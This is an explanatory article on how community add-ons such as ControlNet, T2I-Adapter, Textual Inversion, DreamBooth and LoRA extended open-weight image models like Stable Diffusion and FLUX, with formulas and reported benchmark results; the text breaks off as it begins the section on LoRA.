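# How community add-ons expanded open image models after release

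## What is an open image model, and what can be added to it?

A text-to-image model is a neural network, or several working together, that turns a written description into a picture. Its abilities depend on its weights, the hundreds of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A developer can publish the weights or, as OpenAI did with DALL-E, keep them on its own servers and give customers only the pictures. A model has open weights if anyone can download the weights and run and modify the model, even if the licence forbids some uses.

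Publishing an image model's weights lets other people extend the model. Since 2022 they have made small files and methods that give image models abilities they lacked at release, such as drawing a figure in a given pose, drawing one particular dog or editing a photograph from written instructions. A base model is an image model as its developer released it, and an add-on is any file or method made after release that changes what a base model can do.

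Many early add-ons extended Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public on 22 August 2022. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, with support from the research communities EleutherAI and LAION. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) that one crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* estimated that the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good home computer could run it. Three weeks later it could run in 3.2 gigabytes, though its speed fell by a tenth, according to Hugging Face's *What's new in Diffusers?* (2022). Hugging Face hosts the model's weights and develops Diffusers, a software library for running such models.

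The licence allowed commercial use and forbade deliberately harmful output, but nothing in the files enforced it. Stability AI also bundled a safety classifier, a separate program that removes unwanted pictures after the model generates them. Stability AI told users that the classifier's parameters "can be readily adjusted".

### How a diffusion model draws

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time until a picture is left. Training runs the process in the other direction. Take a training picture $x_0$ with its caption $c$, a random step number $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$, and a sheet of noise $\epsilon$ the size of the picture, in which every value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Then mix picture and noise in proportions that depend on $t$:

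$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The developer sets the numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. They fall from nearly 1 at the first step, where the picture is almost intact, to nearly 0 at the last, where hardly anything but noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and its job is to output the noise. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is the squared error between the true noise and the predicted noise:

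$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ is the network's prediction, and $\theta$ stands for all its weights. The double bars with the exponent mean squaring the difference at every position and adding up the results, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random pictures, captions, noise and steps. The training program generated the noise, so it can check the predictions without a person grading them.

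*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) obtained this loss by dropping the weighting factors from a more principled objective, a bound on the probability that the model gives to its training data. This makes nearly clean pictures count for less, so training can concentrate on the harder, noisier ones. The simpler loss also works better in practice, according to *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021).

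To draw a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and uses the network to estimate what noise it contains. It uses that estimate to compute a slightly cleaner version, then repeats the process on the result. *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (Hugging Face, 2022) recommends about 50 rounds. With 15, its test picture of an astronaut riding a horse kept its layout, but the suit and the shape of the horse came out wrong.

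### The parts of the model

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the research behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved this procedure from pixels to compressed images. Most of the information in a digital picture is fine detail that people barely perceive, and training the most powerful pixel-based models could take between 150 and 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. So they first trained an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, and the decoder turns the latent image back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour channels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The model adds and removes noise on this grid, so $x$ in the formulas above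 stands for a latent image, and the decoder runs only once, at the end.

A second part, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and leaves it unchanged. The encoder returns 77 vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and each vector has 768 numbers. Short prompts are padded to 77 tokens.

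Most of the weights are in the denoising network, which is a U-Net. It has 860 million, compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to a copy of the developers' README file on Ecosyste.ms. The U-Net shrinks the latent image in stages to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again, while shortcut connections carry detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

The prompt enters the U-Net through layers of cross-attention, which compute

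$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = ZW_Q,\quad K = CW_K,\quad V = CW_V$$

The matrix $Z$ has one row for each position in the picture as the U-Net represents it at that layer, and $C$ has one row for each token of the prompt. The learned weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ give every position a query and every token a key and a value. The product $QK^\top$ scores each position against each token, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores from getting too large. Softmax then turns each position's scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and the position receives a blend of the tokens' values in those proportions. In this way, a region that is turning into a horse can take most of its information from the word "horse". Several add-ons work at this point, since a similar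 layer can bring in something other than text.

Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt too loosely, and Stable Diffusion therefore relies on classifier-free guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

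The number $w$ is the guidance strength. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the formula returns the network's ordinary prediction for the prompt. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5. Very high values produce pictures that match the prompt but look much alike. To prepare the network for empty text, the developers left out the caption in 10 per cent of cases during the last stage of training.

Recent models keep this plan but replace most of the parts. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhang and Tang, 2024), a survey updated through 2026, reports that transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have largely displaced the U-Net since 2024. Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image also train the network on a different target, the straight-line direction from noise to picture, though the loss is still a squared error. For text encoding, recent models have moved from CLIP to full language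 models and models that read text and pictures together. Add-on makers must repeat work as a result, because weights shaped to fit the layers of one architecture will not fit those of another.

### What Stable Diffusion could do at release

The README described scripts for generating an image from text and for making a variation of an existing image. The second task worked by adding some noise to the user's image, then removing it guided by a prompt. A "strength" setting between 0 and 1 controlled how much noise was added. In the developers' example, a rough sketch became a detailed fantasy landscape at a strength of 0.8. Near 1, the results varied widely and were no longer consistent with the input.

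The weights released on 22 August could already do inpainting (filling a masked area of an image) in rough form, but they needed a program to do it. Unofficial demonstrations using those weights appeared soon after release and "worked reasonably well", according to *Releases*, Hugging Face's change notes for its Diffusers library. Hugging Face had an experimental version of inpainting in the library by 12 September. About two months after the release, it switched to a version of the model that Runway had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) for inpainting.

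The developers acknowledged many of the model's weaknesses in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, Rombach's research group. These include legible text, arrangements such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and "faces and people in general". Three weaknesses matter most for what followed. The first is poor control over pose and layout, which are hard to describe in words. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) describes users who edit a prompt and inspect the result, often many times, to get near the picture they have in mind.

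Prompts were also limited in specifying identity. A user could ask for a dog but not for their own dog, because no word in the model's vocabulary stood for that animal. Image variation helped little. At low strength it returned the input mostly unchanged, including the pose and background, and at high strength it could change the dog along with everything else.

Stable Diffusion's model card mentions modifying images, but users had to describe the finished picture rather than give a command such as "make it winter", because the model was trained on pictures paired with captions. InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned for editing, could follow such commands. It was added to Diffusers in version 0.12, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*.

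### Changed weights, adapters and methods without training

The most direct way to extend a base model is to change its weights by fine-tuning. People can then share the result as a derivative model. Waifu Diffusion, for anime, and Japanese Stable Diffusion, trained on 100 million images with Japanese captions, both came out within three weeks of the release. A model fine-tuned on little data can lose some of what it learned in its original training. A model can also lose an ability by design. SD Image Variations takes a picture in place of a prompt, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *IP-Adapter* that this kind of fine-tuning removes the original ability to generate images from text. Users also can't transfer the new ability to other derivative models.

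An adapter avoids both problems. Its maker leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small component that attaches to the model. ControlNet, by Zhang and colleagues, works this way and lets users control pose and layout. So does IP-Adapter, which adds a second set of cross-attention layers to process a reference picture. It has about 22 million parameters, roughly a fortieth of the U-Net's, and Ye and colleagues found that it also works on models that other people had fine-tuned from the same base. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, stores a change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. It is a borderline case because users can merge it into the base model's weights after training, but it counts as an adapter because the base stays fixed during training and the LoRA is shared as a separate small file.

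Some methods need no dataset or training, so anyone with the weights can try them at once. They only alter the calculation while the model generates an image. A negative prompt, for example, replaces the empty text in the guidance formula with a description of what the user does not want, so that each step moves away from it. Cross Attention Control changes the share of attention that softmax assigns to each word, which lets a user swap a cat for a dog or make the word "rocks" count for less. Zhang and colleagues judge that training-free techniques can handle image variations and inpainting, but that generating an image from a depth map or a pose usually requires learning from examples.

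The community that extended open image models included hobbyists as well as university and company laboratories. A contributor known as shirayu led the work on negative prompts. When Diffusers added Textual Inversion, a way to teach the model a new concept from three to five pictures, users shared over 200 concepts in a couple of days. ControlNet came from Stanford University, and IP-Adapter came from Tencent AI Lab. Runway is harder to classify because it had helped build Stable Diffusion, so its inpainting version is closer to a second release by the developers than to outside work.

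### Measuring the gain

Ecosystem uplift is the gain in capability that a base model gets from add-ons made by others after release. As a quantity, it is the difference in score on a fixed task with and without the add-on:

$$U = S(\text{base model with add-on}) - S(\text{base model alone})$$

$S$ is the score under one set of test cases and one scoring rule. Suppose a test consists of 200 target poses, and the score is the share of pictures in which the figure matches its target. If the base model manages 30 and the same model with an adapter manages 150, the uplift is 60 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

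Both runs need the same number of steps and the same guidance strength, since changing either setting changes the pictures. Similarly, Zhang and Tang decline to rank models across papers because reported scores depend on data, resolution, sampling budget and test method. The choice of baseline can matter just as much. The unofficial inpainting demonstrations of 2022 were a large uplift over the two scripts in the README, although they changed no weights. Users benefited, but the developers could have found the same gain before release by writing the same program. Runway's fine-tuned version would show a smaller gain over those demonstrations than over the scripts. An uplift figure therefore means little without knowing what the base model was allowed to use.

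An uplift figure also applies to only one task, and it can be negative. SD Image Variations was better than Stable Diffusion at following a reference picture, but on a test of written prompts it would lose nearly all of the base model's ability.

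## How did add-ons give users control over pose and layout?

ControlNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2023, takes pose and layout from a picture called a control map instead of from the prompt. An edge map shows the outlines of a scene as thin lines. A depth map uses shades of grey to show how far each point is from the camera, and a pose skeleton marks a person's joints and connects them with lines. Users can draw a control map themselves or make one from an existing photograph with a detector, a program that finds edges, depth or joints.

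Detectors also let researchers build training sets without labelling pictures by hand. For one pose version, Zhang and colleagues ran a pose detector on pictures from the internet and kept those in which it found at least 30 per cent of a body's key points. This gave them 200,000 examples, each with a skeleton, a picture and a caption.

### How ControlNet works

Zhang and colleagues froze the U-Net's weights and trained a copy of part of it on this data. They expected problems from fine-tuning the whole model, because the largest datasets for one kind of map usually hold about 100,000 pictures, 50,000 times fewer than the collection used to train Stable Diffusion. A large network can memorise such a small set and lose abilities it learned earlier.

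The copy covers the 12 blocks (groups of layers) in the U-Net's shrinking half, or encoder, and the middle block. It starts with the original's weights, so it can already recognise shapes and objects, but training can change them. It receives the same noisy latent image, step number and prompt as the original, plus the control map. A four-layer network first reduces the map from 512 by 512 pixels to the latent image's 64 by 64 grid. ControlNet then adds the copy's outputs to the original's middle block and to the 12 shortcut connections that lead to the enlarging half.

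The copy and the original meet through what Zhang and colleagues call zero convolutions. At each position of the grid, such a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and adds a constant. All its weights and constants are 0 when training begins. For a single block, the whole arrangement is

$$y_c = \mathcal{F}(x;\Theta) + \mathcal{Z}\bigl(\mathcal{F}(x + \mathcal{Z}(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\bigr)$$

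Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the block, $x$ is its input, and $c$ is the reduced control map. $\Theta$ are the frozen weights and $\Theta_c$ are the copy's weights. $\mathcal{Z}$ is a zero convolution, with weights $\Theta_{z1}$ on the way into the copy and $\Theta_{z2}$ on the way out. The first term is what the base model would compute without ControlNet. The second is ControlNet's contribution, which starts at exactly 0, so the model initially produces the same images as before.

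It may seem that a connection whose weights are all 0 would stay at 0. A case with one number shows why it does not. Let the output be $z = wx$, with weight $w = 0$ and input $x = 2$, so that $z = 0$. Suppose the loss would rise by 0.5 for each unit added to $z$. This rate is the upstream gradient, and the chain rule gives the gradient for the weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot x = 0.5 \times 2 = 1$$

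With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to $0 - 0.1 \times 1 = -0.1$, and the same input now produces $-0.2$. The weight could move because its gradient depends on the input, which was not 0.

The gradient passed back into the copy does depend on the weight. It is $0.5 \times 0 = 0$ in the first step and, if the upstream gradient stays the same, $0.5 \times (-0.1) = -0.05$ in the second. The copy's own weights therefore don't change until the second step. The incoming zero convolution also gets its first update in that step, so the control map cannot affect the picture until the third.

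Zhang and colleagues tested whether the zeros mattered by replacing them with random starting values. Control became about as weak as in ControlNet-lite, a cut-down version with a single new layer in place of each copied block. They concluded that random noise had ruined the copied weights early in training. ControlNet-lite failed when the prompt was empty or did not name the objects in the sketch, while the full version still worked. The copied blocks can evidently recognize what a sketch shows, such as a house, as well as pass on its lines. Zhang and colleagues encouraged this by removing the prompt from half of the training examples.

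The same ability can go wrong. In one of the failures that Zhang and colleagues show, the model seems to have mistaken the input for farmland seen from above, and the prompt "a glass of water" did not fully correct the error.

The model also learns to follow the map suddenly during training. In a test with the prompt "apple", it did not yet follow the map at 6,100 steps but did at 6,133. This change typically came between 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The pictures looked good throughout because the base model was intact. Anyone who stopped a trial run at 4,000 steps could easily conclude that the method did not work.

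### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues asked 12 people, ten amateurs and two with artistic or design knowledge, to rank pictures that five methods had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches. The best rank counted as 5 and the worst as 1. ControlNet averaged 4.22 for picture quality and 4.28 for fidelity to the sketch. An earlier method, Sketch-Guided Diffusion, scored 3.21 and 2.31 in the researchers' own re-implementation. Stronger guidance raised its fidelity to 3.28 but cut its quality to 2.52, a trade-off that ControlNet largely avoided. ControlNet-lite scored 3.93 and 4.09, and with 12 judges, so small a gap is weak evidence that the full ControlNet is better. The participants ranked no pictures from Stable Diffusion alone, so the study does not directly measure how much ControlNet improves on the base model.

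A second test used an automated score instead of people's opinions. It drew on ADE20K, a collection of photographs with every region labelled, for example as wall or sky. Zhang and colleagues generated pictures from these label maps, then ran a detector called OneFormer on the results to check whether it found the same regions. The score was intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. ControlNet scored 0.35, and three older methods scored between 0.21 and 0.31. OneFormer scored only 0.58 on the real photographs, so 0.58 is a more sensible ceiling than 1. ControlNet reached about 60 per cent of that ceiling, so it gave users real control over layout, though the control was far from exact.

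The third result looks bad for ControlNet. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of generated pictures with a set of photographs. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

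A lower score means that the generated pictures, as a set, are statistically more like the photographs. Stable Diffusion scored 6.09 without layout conditions and 15.27 with ControlNet and a segmentation map. The higher score does not mean that each controlled picture looked worse. An automatic score for visual appeal barely changed, from 6.32 to 6.31, and the score for how well the pictures matched their prompts stayed at 0.26.

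Zhang and colleagues point out that a useless add-on that never changed the picture would keep the better score of 6.09. They suggest that controlled pictures may be harder to generate, that Stable Diffusion may have been tuned more for this benchmark, or that ControlNet may have needed different settings. They did not test these explanations.

### The cost of adding depth control

The experiment that best shows the value of open weights compared ControlNet with a version of Stable Diffusion 2 that followed depth maps, released by the base model's own developer, Stability AI. The company had added an input channel for depth and continued training the whole network on more than 12 million images, using thousands of GPU hours on a cluster of A100 data-centre processors. Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for the same task on 200,000 images in about 120 hours, using one RTX 3090 Ti, a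 consumer graphics card.

They then showed the 12 participants 100 labelled pictures from each model to teach them to tell the two apart. The participants next saw 200 new pictures and had to say which model made each one. Their average precision was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Participants on average thus could not reliably tell ControlNet's images from the other model's, though ControlNet was trained on about a sixtieth as many images. Both models started from trained Stable Diffusion weights, so ControlNet needed less data to add depth control, not to build an image model from scratch. The spread around the average was 0.17, wide enough that some participants may have done clearly better than chance. The test also did not measure how exactly the images followed the depth map, so the two models may still differ in that respect.

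Most of the ControlNets that Zhang and colleagues released took more computing than that, as their training records show:

| Control map | Training images | GPU hours (A100) |
|---|---|---|
| Edges (Canny detector) | 3 million | 600 |
| Depth, large version | 3 million | 500 |
| Pose skeleton | 200,000 | 300 |
| Labelled regions (ADE20K) | 20,000 | 200 |
| Surface direction | 25,000 | 100 |

A university group could manage these amounts, and few others had to repeat the work. One trained ControlNet also works with many fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and users can combine several ControlNets to make one picture.

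### T2I-Adapter, a smaller design

T2I-Adapter also appeared in February 2023, from a group at Tencent and several universities. It uses a small new network of 77 million parameters to extract features from the control map at four sizes and add them to the matching levels of the frozen U-Net's encoder. Because this network takes neither the noisy image nor the step number as input, it runs once per picture, whereas ControlNet's copy of the encoder runs at every step. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained each adapter within three days on four V100 processors.

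They also found that layout forms early in denoising, since guidance added only in the middle or last third had little effect. They therefore chose training steps with the rule $t = (1-u^3)\,T$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This draws about 79 per cent of the examples from the noisier half of the process, instead of 50 per cent.

Mou and colleagues argue that such an adapter only connects the control map to knowledge the model already has and does not teach it new drawing abilities. Their smallest version, with 5 million parameters, still gave good control from sketches, which supports this argument. However, ControlNet-lite's failures with empty and vague prompts suggest that although a small adapter can place objects that the prompt names, recognising objects from their outlines alone takes a larger network.

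Their FID scores, where lower is better, improved with layout control, whereas ControlNet's worsened. On 5,000 photographs from the COCO collection, Stable Diffusion scored 24.68 with text alone and 16.78 with a segmentation map added. The baseline in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, which used the same family of models, was 6.09. Because the baselines are so far apart, comparing the two papers doesn't show whether layout control helps or harms picture quality.

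### Control for transformer models

In the newer models a transformer does the denoising, and most have no shrinking half to copy. A transformer like FLUX.1, the 12-billion-parameter model from the German company Black Forest Labs, cuts the latent image into tokens and passes them through a long stack of similar blocks. Add-on makers copy a few of these. The company XLabs AI copied two for its edge-map ControlNet, and *CannyEdit* (2025) gives the rule that joins them to the base model:

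$$Z \leftarrow Z + \beta\,\mathrm{conv}(Z')$$

$Z$ holds the image tokens from a FLUX block, $Z'$ holds those from the block's copy, and conv is a convolution that treats each position separately, as in the original ControlNet. $\beta$ sets the strength of the control, and setting it to 0 leaves only the base model.

Black Forest Labs built such tools too, releasing depth and edge versions of FLUX.1, each as a full model and as a LoRA. AlternativeTo's *Black Forest Labs launches FLUX.1 Tools* (2024) dates the release to November 2024. The company no longer supports them, according to a notice on its *Introducing FLUX.1 Tools* page, but the open weights are still on Hugging Face.

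Larger base models did not reliably give users closer control. *FreeControl* (2025) reports an edge-matching score, where higher is better, of 0.16 for a FLUX.1 ControlNet and 0.23 for the original ControlNet on the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5. The squared error on depth was 47.04 for FLUX.1 and 30.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *PixelControl*. They extracted maps from 2,000 photographs, generated new pictures from those maps, then extracted maps from the new pictures to compare with the originals. OminiControl and PixelPonder, in the table below, are add-ons for FLUX.1.

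| Method | Relative depth error (lower is better) | Edge match, F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ControlNet | 0.451 | 0.493 |
| OminiControl | 0.366 | 0.485 |
| PixelPonder | 0.195 | 0.321 |
| PixelControl | 0.143 | 0.712 |

PixelPonder follows depth much better than ControlNet but follows edges much worse. ControlNet's edge score in this comparison is about twice what *FreeControl* reports for it, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

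PixelControl did best on both measures, with a frozen base model of only 1.3 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the older methods' trouble to the latent image, because compression blurs thin lines and small objects, so their base model works directly on pixels. They also strengthen the control signal near boundaries, except for edge maps, which already consist of boundaries. During training, they extract a map from each generated picture and penalise its differences from the target at four resolutions. The comparison somewhat favours PixelControl, because it was trained on depth maps from Depth Anything 3, the detector that also scored the test, while ControlNet was trained on maps from MiDaS, an older detector.

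Freezing the base model may limit control. Xia, Hanspal and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Investigation of Spatially-Controlled Image Generation with Transformers*, tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, to rule out differences in training data. They fed the control map to a transformer as extra tokens and trained all the weights, then compared this with adapters on a frozen model. Adapters protected picture quality when training data were scarce, but with plenty of data the fully trained model consistently followed the map more closely. A developer with a large dataset and the budget to train everything therefore has an advantage in precision over outside add-on makers.

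### How much control is now built in

Developers have begun to build these controls into the models themselves. The September 2025 version of Qwen-Image-Edit, an open-weight model from Alibaba, accepts depth maps, edge maps, pose key points and sketches without an add-on. Qwen calls this "native support for ControlNet" and illustrates it with sample pictures but reports no scores.

FLUX.2 followed on 25 November 2025. Its open-weight version has 32 billion parameters and combines generation and editing in one model that takes several reference images, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025). It has no separate input for control maps. Black Forest Labs' documentation instead has users supply a picture with the pose, depth map or outline they want and explain in the prompt what to take from it. It warns users not to expect "pixel-perfect structural matching", because the model "interprets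 structure semantically". Black Forest Labs thus promises roughly the right pose and layout without the add-on that Stable Diffusion needed, but not an exact match.

Other people have kept building add-ons for more exact control. Alibaba's PAI team trained *Flux.2-dev-Fun-Controlnet-Union*, a ControlNet for FLUX.2, on 1 million images. It attaches to four of the model's blocks and handles edges, depth, pose and straight lines in one file. By July 2026 a hobbyist tool pack could run up to four control branches on it, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *JLC Flux2 ControlNet v1.0.0* (2026). ComfyUI's *Day-1 Support of Qwen-Image InstantX ControlNet* announced an outside add-on with four kinds of control for Qwen-Image, the text-to-image model related to Qwen-Image-Edit.

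The newer *Diffusion Templates* (Duan, Zhang and Chen, 2026) converts a depth map, outline, pose or map of surface directions into extra keys and values for the attention layers of a 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model. It computes these once, before denoising starts, instead of running a copied network at every step, so the control adds little to the running time. The base model stays frozen, as in ControlNet.

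For users who only need to show roughly where things go, a box is easier to draw than a skeleton. *ConsistCompose* (2025) writes the coordinates of each box into the prompt as text, so the model needs no separate layout encoder. The paper reports a 7.2 per cent gain in the overlap between requested and actual positions after training on 3.4 million examples.

*Level-of-Token Diffusion* (2026) gives FLUX.2 more and finer tokens inside a chosen box or mask, and the main subject tends to appear there. In the paper's test, the subject landed in the chosen region more often than with ordinary FLUX.2 given the same prompt and starting noise but no layout. This comparison shows that the layout works, but not how much the method adds to what FLUX.2 could already do with a reference picture of the same arrangement.

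## How did a model learn a new person, object or style from a few pictures?

A pose skeleton can make Stable Diffusion draw a sitting dog, but drawing the user's own dog takes personalisation, which means teaching a model to depict one particular person, object or style. Three methods brought personalisation to open models in 2022 and early 2023. Textual Inversion adds a word to the model's vocabulary and leaves the network unchanged, while DreamBooth retrains the whole network on a few pictures of the subject. LoRA, which came from research on language models, shrank the files this retraining produces from gigabytes to a few megabytes.

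### Textual Inversion adds a word

A text encoder first looks up each token of the prompt in a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) added an entry to this table for an invented word, $S_*$, and searched for the vector that would make the model reproduce three to five pictures of a subject.

The search uses the same loss as ordinary training. At each step the program pairs one of the pictures with a neutral caption such as "a photo of $S_*$" and works out which small change to the vector would reduce the error. Only the vector changes:

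$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v))\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text encoder's output for a caption in which $S_*$ has the vector $v$, and $\arg\min$ gives the $v$ with the lowest loss. The search starts from the vector of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". The search took about two hours on two V100 processors, and a user could then ask for "an oil painting of $S_*$". In Stable Diffusion, the vector takes up about 3 kilobytes. The method also worked for painting styles, using captions of the form "a painting in the style of $S_*$".

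Gal and colleagues tested whether a careful description could replace the learned word $S_*$ in prompts. They hired people online to describe each subject well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 words or at most 30. With these descriptions, the pictures looked less like the subject and followed the rest of the prompt less well. A user study with 600 answers on each point gave the same results. This comparison comes close to measuring uplift, because the model was the same with and without the learned word.

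Using two or three new words per subject did not improve the likeness and made the pictures harder to edit. More generally, vectors far from those of real words captured more of the subject, but the pictures followed the rest of the prompt less closely.

The main limit is that a new word can only produce what the frozen network can already draw. Gal and colleagues reported that the method often captured the general idea of an object but missed its precise shape. They recognised that personalisation could help someone forge pictures of private individuals, but wrote that their model "does not currently preserve identity to the extent where this is a concern". A more faithful method appeared the same year.

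### DreamBooth retrains the network

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains every layer of the network. The researchers tested it on Google's Imagen and on Stable Diffusion. Each picture of the subject gets the caption "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token and "dog" is the subject's class.

The token has to be rare because the model would first have to unlearn the usual meaning of a common word like "special". A random string such as "xxy5syt00" is no better, since the encoder may split it into single letters, which also have strong associations. Ruiz and colleagues therefore picked short, rarely used tokens from the vocabulary.

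The class noun lets the model apply what it learned about dogs in general, including how they look from behind, to a dog it has seen only from the front. In a test on five subjects, likeness scored 0.744 out of 1 with the right noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. When the caption called a backpack a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical.

However, sharing the word "dog" causes a problem. Training on "a [V] dog" also changes what the model draws for "a dog", and after enough steps every dog starts to look like the one in the pictures. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift. The model may also repeat the few poses it saw in training. Their remedy was a loss with two parts, which for a noise-predicting model like Stable Diffusion is

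$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_{t'}, t', c')\rVert^2\,\right]$$

In the first part, $x$ is a picture of the subject and $c$ is the caption "a [V] dog". In the second, $x'$ is a picture that the original model generated from the caption $c'$, "a dog", before training began. It has its own noise $\epsilon'$ and step number $t'$. Ruiz and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight of the second part, to 1.

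The first part of the loss adjusts the weights to reproduce one particular dog. If that adjustment also changes the network's response to the plain caption "a dog", its predictions for the varied dogs in the second set get worse and the second part of the loss rises. Training therefore favours weights that produce the subject when the caption includes [V] and ordinary dogs when it does not. The second set consists of about 1,000 generated pictures, so the user needs no photographs of other dogs.

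Ruiz and colleagues tested the second part on 15 subjects with Imagen. They measured how closely random members of a class resembled the subject. A high score means the class has collapsed into the subject. The score was 0.664 without the second part and 0.493 with it. Protecting the general class this way slightly reduced likeness to the subject, from 0.712 to 0.684.

DreamBooth needed only three to five pictures, and training it on Stable Diffusion took about five minutes on one A100. The number of pictures mattered more for unusual subjects. In a test of two subjects, going from one picture to four raised the likeness score of a corgi from 0.798 to 0.876 and that of a backpack from 0.494 to 0.604. Typical failures included a backpack changing colour to match its new surroundings, and images that closely resembled a training picture when the prompt was close to the original setting.

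### What the likeness scores measure

To compare methods, Ruiz and colleagues collected 30 subjects: nine pets and 21 objects such as backpacks, stuffed animals and sunglasses. With 25 prompts per subject and four pictures per prompt, each method produced 3,000 pictures. Likeness fidelity, meaning how closely these pictures match the particular subject, then needs a number. The usual approach, as with FID, starts with an image-recognition network, here used to turn one generated picture and one real one into vectors $a$ and $b$. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

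$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is the average over all pairs of generated and real pictures. CLIP-I takes its vectors from CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, so it may give nearly the same vector to two different yellow clocks. The DINO score takes its vectors from the DINO network, which learned from pictures alone by telling individual images apart. Ruiz and colleagues preferred the DINO score because it is more sensitive to the details that separate one clock from another.

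Neither the likeness score nor CLIP-T is enough alone. A method that returned a training photograph every time would get a high likeness score while ignoring the prompt. CLIP-T measures how well the picture matches the prompt by comparing their CLIP vectors.

| Pictures compared with the real subject | DINO | CLIP-I | CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real photographs | 0.774 | 0.885 | n/a |
| DreamBooth on Imagen | 0.696 | 0.812 | 0.306 |
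| DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion | 0.668 | 0.803 | 0.305 |
| Textual Inversion on Stable Diffusion | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.255 |

Real photographs of the same subject score only 0.774, because pose, light and background differ between them. DreamBooth closed almost half of the gap between Textual Inversion's score and that of real photographs. The comparison may slightly understate Textual Inversion's performance, because Ruiz and colleagues used settings from Gal and colleagues' paper, which used a different model.

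People saw a bigger difference than the scores show. In a study with 72 participants, three people judged each of 600 pairs of pictures, with one picture from each method. By majority vote, DreamBooth's picture was the better likeness in 68 per cent of pairs and Textual Inversion's in 22 per cent, with the rest undecided. DreamBooth also followed the prompt better, by 81 per cent to 12.

The DINO score is a weak guide to human preference. Ruiz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between the two, compared with 0.27 for CLIP-I. The test also did not score Stable Diffusion working from a written description alone, so the table compares two add-ons but does not show how much either improves on the base model. None of the 30 subjects was a person.

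### LoRA stores the change in two thin matrices

DreamBooth produced a complete new copy of the network, so a user with ten subjects needed ten copies. At four bytes per weight, each copy of Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes up about 3.4 gigabytes. The same problem was larger for language models. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights, took 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, proposed storing only the change to the weights, in compressed form.

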